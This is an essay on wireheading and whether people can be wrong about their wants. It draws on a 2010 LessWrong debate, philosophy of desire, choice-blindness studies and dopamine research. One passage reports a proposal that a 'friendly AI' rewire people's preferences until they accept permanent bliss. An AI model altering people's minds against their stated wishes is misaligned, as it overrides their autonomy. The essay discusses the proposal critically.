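# Can a person be mistaken about what they want? Wireheading, preference change and the limits of reflective-preference arguments

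## Two arguments that you are wrong not to want wireheading

Wireheading means stimulating the brain directly to produce pleasure or motivation, without the activities that normally cause it. In the usual example, a person with an electrode implanted in their brain feels wonderful while doing nothing. Many people say they would refuse this, even if the pleasure were perfect and lasted for life. The philosophical question is whether they could be mistaken about what they want, as well as about how wireheading would feel.

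Wireheading has a precedent in experiments from the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. The rats pressed the lever over and over and neglected their food. Later research cast doubt on whether this proved overwhelming pleasure, as many people had thought.

The wirehead addict came from fiction, and so, later, did the word. In Larry Niven's *Death by Ecstasy*, a detective story first published in 1969 and set in 2123, police find Owen Jennison dead and grinning in an armchair in his small Los Angeles apartment. A black cylinder in the top of his head is connected by a cord to a wall socket. It is a "droud", the transformer that a "current addict" uses, and Jennison has starved to death with it switched on. *Novella Review* (2025) says that everyone in Niven's world who gets a droud knows that addiction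 will follow, so people there think that addicts have only themselves to blame. The detective, an old friend of Jennison's, cannot believe that he would have chosen this, and that disbelief drives the plot.

The word "wirehead" seems to be slightly newer than that story. A contributor to *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, looked through the 1969 text and found only "current addiction". The term does appear in Niven's 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". Another contributor credited William Burroughs's novel *Naked Lunch* (1959), but from memory and without a page number.

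LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, also records a wider use of the word, for any method that maximises a good feeling but "fails to realize what we value". The wider sense is no help here because, unlike the narrow one, it settles the question by definition. If wireheading always misses what people value, nobody could discover that they had wanted it all along.

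Refusing is not obviously the sensible response. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman (2012) reported that his first reaction to the idea was negative, like most people's, but that he had trouble defending it. He thought people might look down on the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to damage the rest of a person's life, which a wire might not do. He imagined wireheading as a sort of retirement, in which people save enough to pay for their physical care, plug in, and spend their remaining years in euphoria. He could find no real reason to discount pleasure just because electricity had caused it. But the idea of a government forcing the wire on the few who refused repelled him, and he ended the essay undecided about whether to count people's happiness or their preferences.

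### Wants, preferences and liking

A want, as I use the word here, is a state that disposes a person to choose something or bring it about. Someone who wants tea, for example, fills the kettle. A preference is a want for one option over another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee takes the tea when a host offers either.

People want some things for their own sake and other things as a means. A tenant who looks for a flat near her office probably does so because she wants a pleasant life and believes that a short commute will help. Her want for the flat is instrumental, and her want for a pleasant life is intrinsic. If she learned that the flat was over a nightclub, she might immediately stop wanting it but still want a pleasant life just as much.

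Liking is the pleasure a person gets from having a thing. Wanting and liking usually occur together, but not always. In Kaufman's example, a small child wants a hot coal and demands it, but would not like it at all. Most adults have had the opposite experience of knowing they would enjoy a party but feeling no urge to go.

A person who refuses wireheading may fully accept that they would like it but deny that they want it. The two arguments below are meant to show that they could be wrong about what they want.

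### The exchange of January 2010

Both arguments appeared, mixed together, in a LessWrong discussion that began on 25 January 2010, when a member writing as denisbider posted an essay called "Welcome to Heaven". The essay imagined a future with a "friendly AI", a hypothetical machine far more capable than people that acts for their good. It listed three things that people pursue in life: exploring existing complexity, creating more of it, and plain pleasure. denisbider argued that the value of exploring and creating lies in the enjoyment they bring, and that a machine able to rewire brains could supply the same enjoyment without either. denisbider concluded that a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, should want the machine to make as many beings as it can and put them all into permanent bliss. If some people did not want bliss, the machine could modify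 their preferences until they did.

Many replies amounted to "I don't want that". One commenter asked why people should create a world that they do not value, even if they would value it once it existed. Wei Dai, another contributor, pointed out that most utilitarians on the site were preference utilitarians, who aim to give people what they want rather than to maximise pleasure. This seemed to support those who refused wireheading, but Wei Dai then asked how they knew that they did not want it when they had never tried it. He said that a friendly AI might work out what they would prefer if they knew what wireheading felt like, and might conclude that their true preferences were in favour of it.

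Paul Crowley answered that wireheading would be as good as an experience can be, but he still wanted to go on being someone who thinks and acts, even if that made him somewhat less happy. Wei Dai replied that Crowley did not yet know how good the experience would be. Someone who had never felt much pain might mistakenly accept a year of torture in exchange for a year of thinking and doing things. Dai asked why someone who had never felt extreme pleasure could not be making a similar mistake by refusing wireheading.

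Another commenter refused to try wireheading, as they refused heroin, because it would drastically and permanently change what they wanted. Wei Dai said that he was not asking anyone to try it. He thought the machine could easily find out what the person would have preferred and report it.

Kaj Sotala doubted that the word "mistaken" applies at all once a technology can alter minds to any degree. He expanded his comment into a post, *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (Sotala, 2010), which appeared less than thirteen hours after denisbider's. It opens by summarising the argument he meant to refute, that we may not want wireheading now, but our wireheaded selves would probably prefer it, so we might be wrong about what we really want. Sotala added that he had often heard this argument and had even used it himself.

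Wei Dai replied in the comments that he had not made that argument, and he explained what he did mean with an example about ice cream. You have a choice of two flavours and know only their colours. You like red, so you prefer the red one. A friendly AI then tells you that if you knew how both tasted, you would choose the blue. Wouldn't you switch?

Sotala agreed that he would switch, because the news about the taste would help him satisfy an intrinsic preference he already had, for nicer ice cream. If he had intrinsically wanted the best ice cream that was not blue, the same news would not have changed his mind. He suspected that most people who decline wireheading have a preference more like the second one, and that learning exactly how good the pleasure was would not persuade many of them. He allowed that it might persuade some, and that those people could switch.

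Wei Dai then asked Sotala to correct the post, guessing that Sotala had conflated Wei Dai's argument with the one he had heard from others. Sotala added a bracketed note after his opening summary, explaining that Wei Dai's claim was about what we would prefer if we knew what wireheading felt like, not what our wireheaded selves would prefer.

### The arguments, premise by premise

Correcting the attribution matters because it separates two arguments that rely on different judges. One relies on the judgment of a person whose brain the wire has already changed, and the other on the judgment that the person now refusing would make with some added knowledge and no wire.

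The later-approval argument holds that you are wrong not to want something because you would prefer it once it had changed you. Applied to wireheading, it runs:

1. You do not now want to live as a wirehead.
2. Once wireheaded, you would prefer to stay that way.
3. Your present refusal and your later preference are answers to one question, what you really want, so they cannot both be right.
4. The later answer is the one to trust, because by then you have had the experience.
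5. Therefore you are now mistaken about what you want.

Premise 4 is often left unstated, but without it the argument shows only that the earlier and later person disagree. The argument could also be used to defend forced wireheading. When Kaufman considered judging acts by how well they satisfy preferences, he counted only people's present preferences. He noted that if future preferences counted, a defender of forced wireheading could reply that the victims, after experiencing it, might want the current to continue even more strongly than they had wanted to avoid it.

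The informed-preference argument holds that you are wrong not to want something because you would want it if you knew all the relevant facts, including how it feels. Here the steps are:

1. You do not now want to live as a wirehead, and you do not know what that life feels like.
2. You could in principle have that knowledge, and every other relevant fact, while remaining otherwise as you are.
3. With that knowledge you would prefer wireheading.
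4. What you would prefer with full knowledge is what you really want, and a present want that conflicts with it is an error.
5. Therefore you are now mistaken about what you want.

Wei Dai made a weaker argument. He said that an informed person *might* prefer wireheading, and later summarized his point as a warning that people who lack the knowledge perhaps should not be so sure of their refusal. His version needs only a "may" in the third premise, and it concludes "you may be mistaken". The full version shows what someone would have to establish before telling a person who refuses wireheading that they are wrong.

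Neither argument depends on a machine. The friendly AI in Wei Dai's version is a way to imagine someone who knows the answer, and a well-informed friend would do as well if a friend could know it.

### Sotala's position

Sotala's main claim was that no argument can show people to be wrong about what they want. He argued that when someone tries a thing they did not want and then comes to want it, the experience has altered their brain and with it their preferences. On this view, the person has changed, and was not wrong before, although people usually describe such cases as discovering an error. He observed that with the right technology anyone could come to prefer anything, and illustrated the danger with an "anti-wirehead", a person rewired to feel agony and to seek more of it.

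He also denied that a wireheaded person must want to continue. That depends on the wire's design, which could leave its owner craving nothing else, indifferent to whether the current stays on, or enjoying every minute while wanting it to stop. He accepted, though, that people can certainly be wrong about whether they will *like* something.

Some readers found this too strong. One had not wanted to try sushi, tried it under pressure from a friend, and now ate it all the time. This reader thought it surely made sense to call the initial attitude a mistake, but not to say the same of a committed vegetarian who was coerced into eating beef and, to his great distress, found it irresistible. Sotala conceded in reply to such objections that everyday speech does allow for mistakes about wants, and that he had been using "want" in a narrower sense than he had made clear.

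He ended his post by asking, without answering, what makes one way of altering a mind more acceptable than another. Wei Dai responded with a list of ways wants can change, from updating on new evidence to brain damage, and classed his own argument as new evidence.

The premises call for quite different kinds of evidence, some from neuroscience and psychology and some from ethics.

| Claim in dispute | Argument that needs it | Section |
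|---|---|---|
| A person can be wrong about what they want, even for its own sake | Both | What it could mean to be wrong about what you want |
| A wireheaded person would prefer to stay that way | Later-approval | Liking and wanting in the brain |
| People who refuse without knowing the feeling may have misjudged it | Informed-preference | Mistaken forecasts and status quo bias |
| The later preference corrects the earlier refusal | Later-approval | When the changed person approves of the change |
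| A fully informed preference settles what the actual person really wants | Informed-preference | What a fully informed version of you would want |
| You could know how wireheading feels, and knowing it would make you prefer it | Informed-preference | Knowing what an experience feels like |
| The added knowledge would leave you otherwise as you are | Informed-preference | How to tell learning from alteration |
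| Approval carries the same authority whatever route led to it, and whoever agreed to the route | Both | Sequences of changes, and who consents to them |

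## What it could mean to be wrong about what you want

Ruth has lived in a city all her life and wants to move to a cottage by the sea. This could go wrong in at least five ways, and in any of them her friends might say that she was wrong about what she wanted.

Ruth may have a false belief about how to get what she wants. She wants the cottage because she thinks the sea air will help her asthma, but the cottage is damp and would make it worse. If a friend tells her this, she will stop wanting the cottage but still want to breathe easily.

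She may forecast badly. Ruth expects to love the quiet, and by November she cannot stand it.

Ruth may misjudge what is good. She thinks that a withdrawn life is the best kind for a person, but perhaps a life among friends is better, even for someone who would not miss having friends.

Ruth may be wrong about what she wants. She tells everyone that she wants the cottage, but perhaps she never wanted it, since she leaves the estate agent's emails unopened for weeks and feels relieved when the sale falls through.

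Now suppose Ruth has made none of these errors. The cottage is dry, she would enjoy the quiet, she has no false views about good lives, and she really does want to move. If anything is still wrong, it must be the want itself.

A man who refuses wireheading could go wrong in the same ways. He might think the operation more dangerous than it is, expect the pleasure to fade, or overrate achievement. He might also deny wanting the wire only because he would be ashamed to want it. Sotala accepted that people make some of these mistakes. But both arguments for wireheading conclude that the man is mistaken about what he *wants*, which could mean either that his want is incorrect or that he does not know what he wants.

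### Can a want be incorrect?

David Hume thought that a want could not be mistaken. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that passions, which for him included wants as well as emotions, do not represent anything. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it is false if the world is some other way. Ruth's belief that the cottage is dry is false if the walls are wet. But being angry, for Hume, is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and it cannot be false because it does not represent the world as being any particular way.

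Hume argued that when people call a want or fear unreasonable, the mistake lies in a false belief that accompanies it. Someone may fear a thing that does not exist, or choose a means that will not work. The want or fear usually goes away when the belief does. Hume accepted that, on this view, it is not contrary to reason to prefer what you admit is the lesser good for you. If he was right, someone could agree that life on the wire would be better for them and still turn it down without making a mistake.

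One might reply that wants, unlike a person's height, are *about* things. Wanting a cottage is different from wanting a boat. Philosophers who side with Hume can accept this and still distinguish wants from beliefs by what a person should do when the world does not match them. If Ruth believes that she lives by the sea and she does not, she should change her belief. If she wants to live by the sea and does not, the mismatch is no reason to give up the want, and she might move there instead. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit".

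Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, took the comparison further. A woman who daydreams that she has won a prize pictures it as true, but the daydream is not an error because she is not trying to get the facts right. Believing is different because people give up a belief when the evidence turns against it. Velleman concluded that goodness does not constrain desire in the way that truth constrains belief. He thought people can desire only what seems possible, so you can wish that you had been born in another century, but you cannot desire it in the way you desire lunch. He saw no similar rule against desiring what you think is bad. He complained that the typical agent in philosophy is "a square" who acts only for what seems good, and he wanted a theory with room for people who are silly, satanic or punk.

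The rival view is that to want something is to see it as good. Velleman took Donald Davidson as its leading defender, and discussed Davidson's example of a man who adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. Davidson looked for reasoning that would lead the cook to add the sage. "Sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste" do not together give him a reason to do anything. Replacing the second sentence with "It is desirable to improve the taste" gives him one, so Davidson took that to be the natural way to express the want. Velleman objected that small children want things long before they have any idea that something can be worth wanting, and that adults could hardly teach them this idea except by correcting wants they already have.

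Gregory proposes a bolder version in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* On his view, wanting to do something is believing that you have a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of doing it. Beliefs can be false, so wants can be false too. Gregory thinks this explains why wants respond to evidence. For example, if someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the food, the sights and the weather.

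Addiction looks like a counterexample. Gregory imagines Amy, who has used heroin for years and believes she has very little reason to take it, but still craves it. Among his possible answers are that Amy has a weak want for the drug that moves her much more strongly than it should, or that she has a compulsion that is not a want. He similarly separates the feeling of hunger in the stomach from the want to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat.

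These answers are consistent, but they keep wants answerable to reasons partly by not counting some strong urges as wants. Neuroscientists have found a cue-triggered pull towards rewards, called incentive salience, that seems to fit Amy's case. A reader who thinks of that pull as the clearest example of wanting will not find Gregory's view convincing.

A milder theory holds that to want something is for it to *appear* good to you. On this theory, a person could want something they judge not to be good, just as a stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. T. M. Scanlon described having a persistent desire for a new computer, and eagerly reading the advertisements, while judging that he had no reason to buy one. Gregory answers that Scanlon surely thought he had *some* reason, since he would presumably have taken a free upgrade. Gregory also recalls that the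 trailer for *The King's Speech* made the film look excruciatingly dull to him. After critics and friends praised it, he came to want to see it very much, though as far as he could tell it still appeared just as dull.

Gregory's view that wanting is believing you have a reason has an odd result for wireheading. Most people who refuse the wire would grant that the pleasure counts for something. On this view, they already want the wire a little, and any of them who says "I don't want it at all" is wrong. But this doesn't show that they want it *more* than the life they have. To establish that, a defender of wireheading would have to show that they had misjudged how the reasons compare.

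### Can you be wrong about which wants you have?

The title of Sotala's post, *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, makes a claim about people's knowledge of their wants. One commenter pointed out that the post instead argues that a later desire cannot falsify an earlier one, and agreed with Sotala about that. Suppose Ruth says on Monday that she wants the cottage, but on Friday she wants nothing to do with it. Her later desire does not make her earlier statement false, even if she also wishes she had never wanted the cottage. People call this regret or changing one's mind, and it is common and doesn't require brain surgery.

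But the title says that Ruth's *belief* on Monday about what she wanted on Monday could not have been wrong, and no fact about Friday can establish that. Sotala would have needed a further premise, perhaps that people can see their own minds completely. Another reader asked about someone who says "I thought I wanted that, but now I know that I didn't." If nobody can be mistaken about a present want, this person must be either confused or lying. Partly because of this objection, Sotala fell back on his narrower sense of "want".

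So the title claim is too strong, but the wirehead's later approval is still not enough to show that the earlier refusal was a mistake, because that approval appears only after the operation.

How often people are wrong about what they want depends on how they find out what they want. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, begins with an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants coffee. Jim could easily be wrong about Pam but is very unlikely to be wrong about himself, and he earns this authority by drinking the tea when it comes and being visibly satisfied. But Byrne adds that it would not be strange to question whether Jim really wants to run the company, or to stay single forever. The wish to decline a lifetime of electrically induced pleasure is surely more like the wish to stay single, since nothing comparable to drinking the tea would settle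 whether someone really has it.

Byrne thinks we learn what we want by considering our options rather than ourselves. For beliefs, the method is simple. To find out whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining, and if you conclude that it is, you can infer that you believe it. This can hardly fail, because concluding that it is raining is believing it. He suggests a similar rule for wants: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

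This rule can fail. Byrne imagines himself lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would be lovely and would cheer him up. He does not want to go, but if he followed the rule he would wrongly conclude that he did. He thinks he would avoid this mistake because he would notice that he was staying put despite seeing nothing good about it. In his view, the rule mostly works because people mostly want what they think is desirable.

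His matching rule for not wanting says that if an option is undesirable, you should believe that you do not want it. This rule may better describe what happens when people first hear about wireheading. Someone who thinks a wireheaded life would be contemptible may immediately conclude that they don't want it and fail to notice a real attraction to it.

Richard Moran's account leaves less room for error. On his view, as Lawlor (2009) explains in *Knowing What One Wants*, a rational person who asks "Do I want this?" is normally asking whether it is worth wanting. They weigh the reasons and decide, and deciding gives them the want. Someone who does not know what they want has usually not decided yet. Moran allows for wants that people cannot endorse. A patient might believe a therapist who says he wants revenge, but if he sees no reason for it, he will know about the want only as he might know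 about someone else's. Webber (2016) objects that weighing reasons can tell people about their desires only if they already have some other way of knowing them.

Lawlor thinks that people often have to infer what they want from evidence. Her example is Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. Over the following weeks, she notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it feels right. Then she may notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and that what she wants is to have him all over again.

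On this account, people infer their wants from thoughts and feelings that the wants might be causing, and they can pick the wrong cause. Lawlor gives some signs that a person has found the right one. The right answer explains why the same images kept returning, and the images change afterwards. Katherine might stop asking whether she wants another child and start asking how they might manage it. But no sign is certain. Some people hate not knowing, so they grab the first answer and try to live by it, which means that being able to live with an answer does not prove it is true.

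Someone who shudders at the thought of the wire has the same kind of evidence as Katherine. The shudder could come from wanting to go on doing things in the world, disliking surgery, or having watched a relative drink himself to death. A person who sincerely says "I don't want it" could be relying on a wrong guess about which of these caused the shudder. It is fair to ask someone who refuses the wire to check, but not to assume what they will find.

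Ashwell (2010), in *Knowing Our Desires*, criticises accounts on which people know what they want by considering only the options. Judging a thing valuable is a poor guide to wanting it. A dentist can convince you that flossing is desirable without making you want to floss. Burning the family photographs would have some value on a cold night, because it would keep you warm, but you have no desire to do it. Ashwell also considers whether people go by how things *appear*, since flossing may not look attractive even to someone who believes in it. But appearances seem to depend on what people like rather than what they feel pushed to get. Ashwell thinks someone who liked a thing without wanting it would probably know that the push was missing, so people must be paying some attention to themselves as well as to the options.

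In the wirehead case, a man may believe that the wire's pleasure would be wonderful, picture it vividly, and still feel no pull toward it. If he judged his wants only by how attractive the pleasure looked, he would conclude that he wanted the wire.

Ashwell's later chapter, *Introspection and the Nature of Desire*, connects self-knowledge with the dispute between Hume and his opponents. Ashwell argues that if people know their wants directly, without inferring them from anything else, then wants cannot be judgements of value, and they cannot consist entirely of things appearing good. This makes it awkward to tell a refuser both that they know directly what they want and that their want is false, because the direct knowledge counts against the theory on which a want could be false.

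### Choice blindness

In experiments, people have given sincere, detailed reasons for choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen picture and asked for the reasons, but on three trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead.

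The experimenters ran 354 swapped trials, and participants caught only 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair of faces. Even with unlimited time and the less similar pairs, they caught no more than 27% at the time. The detection rate across all conditions was no more than 26% when the experimenters also counted people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. This probably overstates how often an unsuspecting person notices a swap, because anyone who catches one starts watching for others.

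Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found participants' reasons for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had. Someone who had picked a blonde, for example, might say she liked dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as its smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. At least some participants therefore kept traces of their original preference.

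The effect also occurs with foods and drinks, not just photographs. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then sample the chosen one again and say why they preferred it. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, which taste very different, they detected no more than half.

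These people's clearest false belief was about which picture they had chosen. Someone who pointed to the blonde thinks that she pointed to the dark-haired woman. Whether she is also wrong about what she prefers now depends on whether she still prefers the blonde.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick and then had people choose and rate the faces again. Participants who had been handed a rejected face by trickery became more likely to choose it later and rated it higher than before. A participant who then says she prefers the dark-haired woman may be telling the truth, even though her preference began with a false belief about what she had chosen.

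Earlier research had already suggested that choosing changes preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) recounts that people tend to like an option more after picking it and less after rejecting it. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the methods behind those older experiments, examines a flaw in them. If you rate two prints equally, choose one, and then rate it higher, choosing it may have made you like it more. Or you may have liked it slightly more all along, and the first rating was too rough to show it. To avoid this problem, one team had four-year-olds choose without seeing what they were choosing, so that the choice could not reveal an existing preference. The review says that other problems make the results hard to interpret.

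The card trick helps with the same difficulty. The participant pointed to one face and was handed the other, so any hidden preference her choice revealed was for the face she did not get. A shift towards the face she was handed is therefore better evidence that the experiment changed her preference.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the preference change. *The right face at the wrong place* (2023), a more recent experiment that also found it, lists several possible explanations. People may feel a conflict between their real preference and their false belief about what they chose, and change the preference to end it. Believing that they chose something may make them remember it better. Or they may want to be consistent, and so repeat a choice they think they made. The conflict explanation assumes that people had a real preference to begin with, while the consistency explanation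 could work even if they had hardly any.

In *Preference change through choice* (2011), Johansson, Hall and Chater were sceptical about firm preferences in general. They joked that one of the last places to find stable, identifiable preferences is an Eddie Izzard sketch in which an inquisitor offers heretics "Cake or Death?" If many preferences form only when someone asks about them, people have less to be wrong about. That would support the claim in Sotala's title, but it would also weaken the hope that a wise friend could report what someone had really wanted all along.

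It is doubtful how far these experiments apply to wireheading. The strength of a preference affects how often people notice a swap, and few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. Nobody has tried to convince someone firmly opposed to wireheading that he had agreed to it. The experiments do show that a fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the speaker knows why they made it. This applies equally to wireheads who praise the stimulation and to people who refuse it and praise a life of action.

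### Being wrong about what is good

A philosophical hedonist holds that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, friendship and knowledge are good for you only insofar as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. If a wire would give someone more pleasure and less pain than any other life open to them, hedonism implies that life on the wire would be best for them. If they refuse it because they think another life would be better for them, they are mistaken about value.

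This argument does not depend on what the person wants, as denisbider's essay shows. The essay grants that some people do not want permanent bliss and proposes using the machine to change their preferences, which would be unnecessary if they had wanted bliss all along.

Sotala's anti-wirehead, the person rewired to feel agony and to seek more of it, is a case that favors hedonism. Nearly everyone would agree that this is a terrible life. Hedonists can explain why, since they think pain is bad for people because of how it feels, even if they have come to want it. This is harder to explain for someone who thinks that a good life consists in getting what you want, and they may have to say that wants produced in this way do not count.

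Other cases favour wants over pleasure. Heathwood's chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) discusses the theory that what is good for people is getting what they want. He imagines a woman who knows pleasure well but wants other things more, and it is at least plausible that she is better off getting those things. He also cites Peter Railton's principle that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that you can benefit someone by giving them things that will never interest them at all. But John Rawls described a gifted man whose only aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares. A defender of the want theory can insist that the man is no worse off for wanting this, though many people will feel that he is missing something.

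If the hedonist is right about this, the refuser is wrong about what is good for him, but it does not follow that he secretly wants the wire. That would follow only if people always want what is best for them, and Byrne's sofa example suggests that they do not. Gregory's theory links mistakes about what is good more closely to mistakes about what we want, because on his view a false belief about reasons is a false want. But even then the refuser really has the want, and he may know that he has it. Ruth may have no good reason to move to the sea and still be right when she says that she wants to.

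Someone could also refuse the wire while agreeing with the hedonist about what is good for them. A mother might refuse because her children need her, while accepting that her own life would be better with it. To show that she was making a mistake, the hedonist would need an argument about how much she should give up for her children.

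## Liking and wanting in the brain

The later-approval argument assumes that a wireheaded person would prefer to stay wireheaded. People who find this obvious are usually thinking of the rats that would not stop pressing a lever to stimulate their brains, and perhaps of a few human patients who behaved similarly.

### The "pleasure centre"

Olds and Milner found the effect partly by accident. Olds, then at McGill University in Montreal, had put an electrode into a rat's brain and noticed that the rat kept returning to the corner of the enclosure where he had switched on the current. He and Milner built a box with a lever that rats could press to give themselves a brief burst of current, with no other reward. Rats with the electrode in certain places in the brain pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and Olds later found sites at which they pressed it thousands of times an hour.

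Olds concluded that the current felt good, and he called the sites "pleasure centers". Later experiments linked this kind of reward-seeking to dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, so many scientists came to believe that dopamine produces pleasure. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* describes how researchers have since revised that view and now tend to explain the pressing as motivation that need not involve much pleasure.

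A rat's lever pressing shows that it is driven to press the lever, but doesn't by itself show that it enjoys the result. Similarly, many people check their phones a hundred times a day, but few would say they enjoy it every time.

Experimenters can ask a human patient how the current feels. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in the 1950s. His best-known patient was a 24-year-old gay man called B-19. Heath was trying to make him attracted to women, an aim few doctors would defend now. He let B-19 carry a device with a button that stimulated the septal area, a region near the middle of the forebrain where Olds and Milner had also put electrodes. In three sessions of about three hours each, B-19 pressed the button 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, which at its highest was about once every seven seconds. He protested when the staff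 took the device away.

Heath wrote that B-19 was almost overwhelmed by euphoria. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, along with sexual arousal and an urge to masturbate, but the current alone never brought him to orgasm. He probably enjoyed the stimulation to some extent, but it is much less clear that he enjoyed it enough to explain his 1,500 presses. He might have kept pressing because each burst made him want another.

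Heath's earlier work gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he reported that patients will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One man with epilepsy most often stimulated a site that made him irritable. He felt that he was about to remember something, and he kept stimulating the site to try to recall it.

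A later case comes closer to Niven's story of the man who starved to death while a current stimulated his brain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She soon noticed that it also gave her erotic sensations. A Mind Hacks blog post, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), quotes the doctors' account. She kept the current at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her without bringing her to orgasm, and she kept using them despite episodes of a racing heart and other bad effects. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected to wash or look after her family.

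She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her, but soon demanded it back each time. Portenoy and his co-authors concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. She clearly liked something about it, but she also wanted someone to stop her, so the hours she spent at the dial are poor evidence that she preferred to live this way.

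### Measuring liking separately

If an animal can press a lever for something without enjoying it, scientists need a way to measure pleasure that does not depend on how hard the animal works. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, at first shared the common view that dopamine causes pleasure. They changed their minds after taste experiments in the 1980s, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024).

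These experiments used facial expressions to measure liking. A human baby licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, and parents use these expressions to judge whether it likes its food. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. The experimenters ran a sweet liquid straight into a rat's mouth and counted the expressions. The rat didn't have to approach the sugar, press anything or even decide to swallow, so its expressions were good evidence of how much it liked the taste but weak evidence of how motivated it was to get sugar.

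They first lowered dopamine. If dopamine caused pleasure, drugs that block it should have made the rats lick their lips less, but the drugs made no difference. The team then used a poison that destroys dopamine cells, leaving some rats with only 1–2% of the normal dopamine in the main reward regions. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but when the team put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did.

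The rats' facial expressions still changed when the value of the taste changed, which suggests that they were more than a leftover reflex. After the experimenters taught the rats to associate a sweet taste with illness, the rats gaped at it as though it were bitter. A drug that improves taste without acting on dopamine made them lick their lips more at a different sweet liquid.

Raising dopamine made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but their facial expressions again gave no sign that they liked it more.

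Berridge and his colleagues therefore proposed that dopamine supplies incentive salience, the cue-triggered pull towards rewards. For example, the smell of a bakery can draw in someone who was not thinking about food. The cue itself grabs attention and becomes attractive, sometimes so much that an animal will nibble at a metal lever that has come to signal sugar. Berridge and Robinson call this pull "wanting", always in quotation marks, to distinguish it from the ordinary meaning of the word.

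According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, liking depends instead on a network of small "hedonic hotspots", where certain chemicals can make a sweet taste more pleasant. These chemicals include the brain's own opioids, which heroin and morphine imitate. One hotspot lies in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region heavily involved in motivation. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* summarises experiments in which researchers injected an opioid-like drug into the outer part of this structure in rats. Injections throughout this outer part made the rats more eager for food, but only those in one quarter of one section of it increased liking.

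The brain therefore seems to have a large, sturdy system for "wanting" and a small, fragile one for liking, which may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures. This may also make it hard to build a wireheading device that reliably produces pleasure. An electrode placed at random among the brain's reward pathways would be more likely to make someone press its button compulsively than to make them feel bliss.

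These experiments infer liking from rats' facial reactions, and a sceptic could say that they measure only licking, not feeling. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, can, unlike rats, describe what they feel. Robinson and Berridge point to studies in which such patients gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they had become apathetic about pursuing such things.

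### The theory of addiction thirty years on

Robinson and Berridge used this distinction to explain addiction, in a theory they first published in 1993. In some people, taking a drug repeatedly, with gaps between doses, makes the dopamine system increasingly responsive to the drug and its cues, and this change lasts for months or years. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not liking, the "wanting" grows while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and why they may do so without expecting to enjoy the drug much. The theory applies only to vulnerable people. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

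Much of the best recent evidence for the theory comes from people. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop, binge on food or have sex. A few patients crave their dopamine medicine and go from one neurologist to another to collect extra prescriptions, though they don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do.

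In an older experiment, Marian Fischman let cocaine users choose between two buttons. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine so low that the users felt nothing and their hearts showed no response. They told her that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they were pressing the cocaine button more.

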